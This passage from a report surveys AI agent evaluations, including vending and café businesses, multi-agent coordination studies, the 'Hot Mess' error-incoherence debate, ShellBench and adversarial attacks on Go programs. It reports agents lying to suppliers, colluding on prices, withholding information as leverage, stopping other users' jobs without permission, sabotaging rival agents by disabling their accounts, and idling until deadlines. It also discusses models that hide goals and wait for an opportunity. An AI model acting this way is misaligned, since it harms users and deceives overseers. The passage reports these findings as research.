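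Agents estimate how long something took accurately only when they have evidence such as timestamps. With the full record of a finished run, Sol's estimates of its length were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Giving agents a clock is therefore a simple remedy, but it works only if they check it. On one hard question, Fable had 75 seconds to answer but thought for ten minutes before first checking the time, and answered after 15 minutes.

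Following a time limit is a separate skill from forecasting. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable only 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, except on open-ended work, where there was always more to improve.

An agent can keep to the requested time without using it well. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then slept, usually until the time was up. Each agent scored the same at the longest and shortest requested times on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on only about a quarter. But stopping early can greatly reduce the score. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Each agent did each task only once per requested time, so some of these differences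 could be ordinary variation between runs.

### A simulated vending business

Running a business tests an agent's budgeting over months, and an early mistake can leave it without money for later decisions. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced a simulated business called Vending-Bench in 2025. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The agent pays a fee of $2 a day and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the machine and set prices. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can arrive late, and customers can demand refunds. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

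By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182, and the older Opus 4.6 had $8,018. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. The strongest models used their tools at a steady rate all year, showed no sign of deteriorating, and were good at finding low prices. But the company estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

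Some of the newer problems concern honesty more than competence. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a version of the benchmark where several agents compete on the same street, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. A bank balance alone doesn't show whether an agent earned the money through good planning or deception.

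### Real shops and a café

Anthropic tested an agent on similar work in a real shop in its San Francisco office, starting in early 2025. The agent, called Claudius and based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. Anthropic found that Claudius lost money through basic errors. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

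Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius, the agent running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius could reliably find products, set profitable prices and complete sales. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The inventory system also began to show what each item had cost.

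The models, tools and instructions all changed, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had also tired of pressing for discounts. A second agent acting as chief executive helped little. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

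Claudius remained easy to manipulate. It nearly agreed to a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids, and it offered an employee a security job below the minimum wage. A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Later businesses repeated some of the early mistakes. Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen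 without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

The Stockholm café run by Mona, an AI, opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of more than $21,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that less than $5,000 was left after about $5,700 in sales, though much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. By November the café still wasn't profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so we would need to compare it with a similar café run by a human to tell how much of the loss is due to Mona's decisions.

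## Experiments on coordination: when several agents do worse than one

An owner who wants better results can let one agent reason for longer or add more agents. A team can work on several parts of a task at once, but its members have to share what they know, agree on an answer and catch each other's mistakes. To see whether a team is worthwhile, researchers compare it with a single agent that has the same information and budget.

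### Why the budgets should match

Teams usually use more tokens than a single agent, because each member reasons separately and reads the others' messages. Suppose a team solves 60% of a set of problems using 50,000 tokens on each, and a single agent solves 50% using 10,000. The team's lead could come from teamwork or from the extra tokens. To find out which, researchers would need to test a single agent with 50,000 tokens per problem.

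In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) made this comparison on questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single agent and five types of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and two of the team types, across four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Agents debating |
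|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, the models could barely reason. The single agent led at 1,000 tokens, but the debating team almost matched it at 10,000. The single agent also used fewer tokens than the teams under the same limit.

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, helps explain this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write about C. Then

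I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y. A message can leave out a clue but can't add one that wasn't in C, so an ideal reasoner does at least as well with C as with M. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents working in sequence failed 124 questions that the single agent answered correctly. In 23 of these cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

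Real agents don't use all of their context perfectly, so a team can sometimes do better than one agent. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, agents working in sequence did better than a single agent. With 30% replaced, the single agent still did better.

The type of task also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and compute. One type of team did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating websites, where agents can explore different pages in parallel. On planning tasks, where each step must be consistent with earlier ones, every type of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, adds that when the single agent in that evaluation was already strong, adding agents helped little or made results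 worse.

### Two agents with half the facts each

In many real teams, no member starts with all the information. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance suffers in this situation. They chose 32 types of puzzle that a single agent should be able to solve, then split the information between two copies of the same model. In a maze, for example, each agent might see about half the squares, so neither could find the route alone. The agents exchanged messages until one declared the answer final, or for at most 50 rounds. The collaboration tax is

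tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of the pair

Across 11 models, pairs scored an average of 28% lower than the single agent. They scored 44% lower on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% lower on relational puzzles such as questions about family trees, and 15% lower on constraint puzzles such as scheduling. In a further test, one agent received both partial views unmerged.

| Average score, out of 1 | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
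|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One agent, both partial views | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two agents, one view each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

A single agent with both partial views kept at least 93% of its score in every category. Combining the views was therefore fairly easy, and most of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine them by exchanging messages. Lack of time explains little of the loss, since only 4% of completed conversations reached the limit.

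More capable models lost less by working in pairs. The weakest models lost about half their score, while GPT-5 averaged 0.99 alone and 0.93 in a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles.

### Where conversations break down

Classifications of team failures go back to MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of fourteen failure types. MAST groups them into poor specifications, misalignment between agents and verification failures (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, *Beyond the Leaderboard*, 2026). Sun and colleagues instead divided each conversation into four stages: making claims, asking questions, combining information and checking the answer.

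Each stage can fail on its own. In a street-map puzzle, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner never questioned them, and the false walls affected the route they agreed on. In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues but never asked each other for one, and got only one of 12 entries right. Two other agents agreed on the first move through a maze and then stopped, without combining their maps. In another maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

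The invented walls and the missing questions are failures of communication. The pair that never combined its maps failed to integrate its information, and the pair with the impossible route failed to verify its answer.

About two thirds of failed conversations went wrong in at least two stages, so transcripts alone can't show which failure mattered most. Sun and colleagues therefore added an instruction for each stage. Agents had to give a source for every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write a combined summary before proposing an answer, and redo their partner's working before accepting an answer. Together these instructions recovered 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%).

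The agents recovered only 10% without the instruction to redo the working, but 36% without the instruction to write a summary, even though missing summaries had been the best predictor of failure in the transcripts. Verification therefore seems to matter more than the transcripts suggested. The instructions also made agents write about 43% more text per conversation, so part of the improvement may come from extra compute.

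### Knowing who the expert is

A team can also have the right answer and fail to adopt it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. They called the model that did best on each question the expert, and in some runs they told the team which model that was. Each set had 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

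| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's main finding is that teams fall short by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those figures come from teams that didn't know who the expert was, although according to the abstract they hold even when the team knows. When the team did know, the shortfall was about 4% to 24%.

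The shortfall is also measured against a demanding standard, the score of a team that always follows a member with the right answer. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five sets, and teams that did know beat it on four. The second result doesn't show that discussion helped, because those teams learned which model was strongest on each question, and an owner with that information could have used that model's answer without a team.

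The evidence that teams ignore a known expert comes mainly from older, smaller models. Teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ranked 15 items by their usefulness after an imagined crash on the Moon. One member of each team acted as the expert, and only that member received an expert's reasoning. The team's error was 79% higher than the expert member's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 82% higher when they did.

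The transcripts suggest that agents compromised too readily. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would land on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse relative to the expert, and teams that deferred to the expert did better.

Compromise also explains why larger teams might do worse. If an expert correctly places an item third and three others place it eleventh, their average is ninth. With seven others, the average is tenth. Pappu and colleagues found that the shortfall grew as teams went from two to four and eight agents. However, compromise also protected teams from sabotage, since an agent instructed to mislead the others did little damage. Training agents to defer to anyone who seems expert could remove that protection.

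### When helping brings no reward

Agents may also fail to cooperate even when they understand how. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which ten copies of a model complete tasks over 20 rounds. Each task needs four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents, and a public directory shows which agent has each piece. Agents lose nothing by sharing information, and they are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. But each agent's own payoff depends only on the tasks it completes, so it gains nothing directly from helping others.

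A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50% of it. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies.

| Model | Agents decide everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
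| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

When o3 automatically received whatever it requested, it nearly matched the program, so it could request information and finish tasks. When it only had to answer requests and submit its work, it did very badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information well but was poor at requesting it or submitting tasks.

The method doesn't separate the two causes perfectly. Automating requests should have made the game easier, yet o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%. The large number of automatic requests may have changed the model's behaviour.

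Other evidence points to incentives. About 39% of o3's private reasoning entries mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output, and a written procedure for cooperating raised it by 83%.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and group performance, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a substantial relationship. They did show that a more capable model can cooperate much worse than a weaker one from the same company.

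### Different users, one shared resource

Agents' interests can conflict more directly when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with a team of agents each serving one user. The experiments used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a token budget too small for all their jobs, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients sharing a full clinic calendar, and groups sharing a food order or a booking.

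| Setting and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue, share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator fulfilled one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the team did. Lack of compute doesn't explain the gap. Running every arrangement once in three of the settings took about 5.4 billion tokens, and teams that could exchange messages used about 3.4 billion of them.

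Part of the problem was communication. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the message had reached its context in only 47–67% of cases. Many agents placed the order before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the failures for Opus 5, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without the rule.

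In the clinic, better communication would have helped less. When Opus 5's team failed to book a patient with scattered information, at least one agent had learned all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages could even be harmful. Opus 5's teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they used only shared notes and the calendar, but in 69.5% when they could also message each other.

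When agents shared a token budget, none took responsibility for the group. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide harm to individual users.

Simple changes often closed the gap, but no single change worked everywhere. The Opus 5 clinic team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when its agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. That beat the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator might also have improved with similar instructions. In the token budget experiment, adding a leader that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In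 the group order experiment, letting only a leader check out made almost no difference.

### Where teams win

Teams do best when agents can work independently. In OverclaimBench, for example, delegating parts of a file review to subagents produced more complete reviews. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, use Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, to predict how much time a team can save. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can speed it up by at most

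S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% can. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of up to five agents on coding tasks, with the work assigned in advance. Highly parallel tasks sped up the most, though usually by less than the limit, and tasks with long chains of dependent steps sped up by almost nothing.

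A search for software vulnerabilities is easy to divide among agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 projects and shared their findings on a forum. Using Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token, but it could search everywhere, whereas the separate agents had to stay in each project's core code. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so using both was worthwhile.

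A team can also do better at its assigned goal by neglecting other constraints. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated consultancies and software teams on 12 tasks where profit conflicted with ethics. In one task, agents designed a policy for treating hospital patients, and cutting costs meant missing more cases of sepsis. On average, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

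Single agents refused more often, which explains part of that gap, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Agents working on a narrow part of the task tended to lose sight of ethical constraints on the whole task. If one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The scenarios deliberately set profit against ethics, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way.

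### Larger teams and newer models

Many of these results come from small teams of older models, but *Worse Together* tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its clinic teams had 17 to 52 agents. Poor coordination therefore affects newer models too, although the size of the loss depends heavily on the model and task.

Anthropic's tests suggest that newer models are improving unevenly. In one test, four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

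Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game. Teams using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared files. All the games were poor, so better coordination didn't make up for poor judgment about what makes a game fun.

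Copies of the same model often make the same choice, which causes problems in large teams that tests on pairs can miss. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents competed for a limited job queue, they all flooded it, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. This similarity also makes copies less useful as reviewers of each other's work.

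Conflicting instructions can turn poor coordination into sabotage. Anthropic told three agents each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. Every model tested began by sabotaging the other agents, for example by disabling their accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. Mythos 5 sometimes locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so a more capable model can do more damage before it cooperates.

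Training may change these results further. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models trained for teamwork would replace teams coordinated by prompts. Large teams have already succeeded at some very hard problems. Paliskara and colleagues note, for example, that many agents worked together on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics. Proving a theorem suits a team better than managing a shared calendar, because an agent can check a step in a proof without knowing what its author wanted.

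None of these experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the percentages may not apply to the largest teams of late 2026. The causes are more likely to apply, since recent models still left messages unread and failed to act on information they had. A direct test would run one of the newest models as a single agent and as a team of 50, with the same total budget for each, on both parallel tasks and tasks with many dependent steps.

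## Repeated and adversarial tests: are the failures random or systematic?

An agent that fails 10% of its tasks may have a 10% chance of failing each one, in which case a second attempt will usually succeed. Another agent with the same score may always fail the same 10% of tasks and complete the rest, so retrying doesn't help. Researchers can't distinguish these agents by running each task once. They have to repeat the same tasks many times or search for tasks that an agent reliably fails.

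### Splitting error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to study how capable models fail. Its title comes from the hot mess hypothesis, which co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed in 2023. The hypothesis is that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, so a single goal explains less of what they do. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence.

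The survey measured opinions, so Hägele and colleagues looked for a quantity they could measure in a model's behaviour. They used a standard statistical split:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

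error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A score of 1 means its average answer is correct and all the error comes from differences between runs. To score a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error.

The main tests were GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge questions), SWE-bench Verified (coding tasks), and a set of questions about AI safety. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. In the multiple-choice tests, the prompts used ten different sets of worked examples, with three answers for each set. The measured variance therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

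Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected. Its choice switched between the two options in almost every run, but they picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To rule out question difficulty as the cause, Hägele and colleagues also compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were much more incoherent.

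This comparison removes differences between questions, but a model may still reason for longer in the runs where it has become confused. When Hägele and colleagues increased reasoning directly, by giving models larger budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a symptom of inconsistent errors than their cause.

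The effect of model size depended on difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions but less consistent errors on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell with size at every level of difficulty, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions.

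The easy questions may look more consistent partly because of mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer counts as consistently wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume the key has no such mistakes. As models improve, wrong keys would account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As model size increased, the models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that these models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The largest model had 5 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Qwen3-8B, so this is weak evidence about the agents people use.

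### A rare mistake that is always the same

A simple example shows what error-incoherence can miss. Suppose an agent pays the right account with probability 1 − e and otherwise always pays the same wrong account. Write the right payment as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), so that the agent's average answer is (1 − e, e). With squared error, known as the Brier score, this gives

bias² = e² + e² = 2e²

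variance = (1 − e) · 2e² + e · 2(1 − e)² = 2e(1 − e)

The total error is 2e, so error-incoherence is 1 − e. If the agent pays the wrong account in 1% of runs, its error-incoherence is 0.99, even though every failure is identical and may benefit the same thief.

If the agent instead chose at random among three wrong accounts in that 1% of runs, it would score 0.993. At low error rates, the measure barely distinguishes one repeated harmful act from a mixture of slips. The difference is clearer at high error rates. An agent that is always wrong scores 0 if it always makes the same mistake, and 0.33 if it picks evenly among three.

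For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than the Brier score. This measure averages the logarithms of the model's probabilities across runs, so an answer that appears in only 1% of runs almost disappears from the average. If the agent gives definite answers, its bias is then close to zero and its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1. The objection is therefore at least as strong for this measure, and it also holds for the coding measure, which records which automatic tests pass in each run. An agent that fails the same tests in 1% of runs, and otherwise passes everything, has an error-incoherence of 0.99.

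The score can be very different when a model gives a probability for each option instead of picking one, as Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini did in the paper's main results. Suppose a model gives the right option 90% and a wrong one 10% in 99 runs out of 100, and reverses the two figures in the remaining run. Its error-incoherence on the main measure is only about 0.14, even though reversals are exactly as common as before, because most of its error now comes from the 10% it gives the wrong option in almost every run.

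Thirty runs are also too few to study rare acts. An act that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30. Hägele and colleagues checked that 30 runs give stable averages across a set of questions, but they note that the averages for single questions may not be stable.

Error-incoherence is more useful for finding out whether failures depend on the question. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of the time on a set of 100 questions. One has a 1% chance of making the same mistake on each question, and scores 0.99. The other always makes the mistake on one question and never on the rest, and scores 0. The measure therefore indicates how much the result would change if the agent tried the same question again. It doesn't measure how much harm a failure does or whether separate failures serve the same goal.

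### Criticism and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the low-error objection with a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. The post asks why the model's high score should reassure anyone that it won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between runs and over time. The payment example shows that a high score doesn't imply such variation, since all of that agent's failures have the same result.

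The post also objects that the paper ignores models that hide their goals and wait for an opportunity. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. This is true if a test question reliably triggers the behaviour, but a model that behaves well in every test makes no errors to split into bias and variance.

Critics and authors disagree less about model size than the tone of the exchange suggests. The post describes the results as mixed and leaning against the claim that larger models are more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that two of the three settings, the survey and the tiny models trained to imitate a program, show a clear positive relationship, but he concluded only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. Both sides describe the results for ordinary language models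 as mixed.

Much of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which suggests muddled thinking or the lack of a stable goal. One author conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the subject. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also revised the accompanying blog post, parts of which he agreed were sloppy. The wording matters because the paper predicts that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents, and variation between runs is not enough to support that prediction.

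A commenter on the post objected that good behaviour can be random, since a poker player who never varies her bluffs is easy to beat. This is a problem only if the test counts variation as error. If two different programs both pass every test, the difference between them adds nothing to the variance. But a test that accepted only one particular bet would penalise a player for bluffing well.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models, so they can't support conclusions about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that a single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

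### Everyday tasks, three attempts each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on 100 tasks modelled on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. In a typical task, the agent gets a request of about 43 words and a folder of nearly 200 files, including emails, receipts, calendars and outdated records. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. Each model runs in several harnesses, the programs that let it read files and take actions.

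ShellBench came out in November 2026. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported 53,100 attempts by 12 models, and a December revision extended this to 84,600 attempts by 19 models. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average pass rate in both versions, at 62.5%. At the highest effort setting alone, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 66.4%.

Each combination of model, harness and effort setting attempted each task three times. The table compares the results with those of an imaginary agent that has a 62.5% chance of passing each task.

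| | Single attempts passed | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Agent with an equal chance on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |
| Average of all models and harnesses | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |

Koc stresses that Astra passed all three attempts only 48.8% of the time, which is a problem for anyone who needs dependable work. But that is twice the rate that chance alone would give. Astra also failed all three attempts 24.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the imaginary agent. About two thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times, so most of its failures recurred when it tried again.

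These figures also give a rough error-incoherence for Astra. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), and the chance that three attempts give a mixture of passes and failures is 3p(1 − p). Astra had mixed results 26.3% of the time, so its average variance is 0.263/3, or about 0.088. The average error is the failure rate, 0.375. Hence

error-incoherence ≈ 0.088 / 0.375 ≈ 0.23

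The imaginary agent would score 0.625. By this measure, roughly three quarters of Astra's error is consistent failure on particular tasks. The figure isn't directly comparable with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how the agent failed. An agent that fails a task three times for three different reasons counts as consistent.

In one task, agents had to choose a restaurant for four people, two of whom had allergies. A saved web page listed one restaurant as open, but a newer email explained that it had closed for a private party. Another restaurant had a free table, but at the wrong branch. Across all models, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. In 518 attempts, agents failed solely because they didn't name every file that supported the choice, although the request asked for the exact files. A different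 model would often have made the same omission.

In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that omissions caused 51% of failures to complete tasks, and that agents had already gathered the missing information in 87% of those cases. Many ShellBench failures therefore seem to come from how agents write up their work. Some are minor, since the four diners would still have ended up at the right table.

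*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of attempts failed a safety check in November. The rate rose to 17.1% in December because of the models added in between. Even among attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 11.2% failed a safety check.

Some safety failures were common across models. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or an early release of funds. In another task, 76% of attempts didn't properly plan around a child's school pickup. An agent could fail that check by leaving the pickup out of a note, so Koc and colleagues warn against reading these rates as counts of actual harm.

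The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Its verdicts on single requirements matched those of human reviewers 89.9% of the time, but the reviewers confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the sample. Random grading errors would make agents look less consistent than they are, while a requirement that the judge always misinterprets would make them look more consistently wrong than they are.

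### Superhuman programs with a reliable weakness

Ordinary testing with ShellBench reveals tasks that agents fail repeatedly. Other weaknesses can be so rare in normal use that only someone looking for them will find them. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an openly available Go program, plays better than the strongest humans.

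*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they didn't play Go well. They won by luring it into serious blunders. In the best-known method, the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's, and the adversary then surrounds and captures the ring.

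The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness wasn't specific to one network. Human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained the program on positions people had constructed to expose the weakness, trained it against a succession of new adversaries, and changed the design of its neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the cyclic attack.

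These tests date from June 2024, so we can't tell from them whether the latest Go programs are still vulnerable. They do show that fixing known examples of a weakness may not remove the underlying weakness. Such weaknesses should be easier to fix in Go than in most domains, because the rules are simple and the programs are extremely strong.

### Why averaging removes some errors and not others

Averaging works when mistakes are independent. If an agent answers a question E times and its owner averages the answers, the expected squared error is

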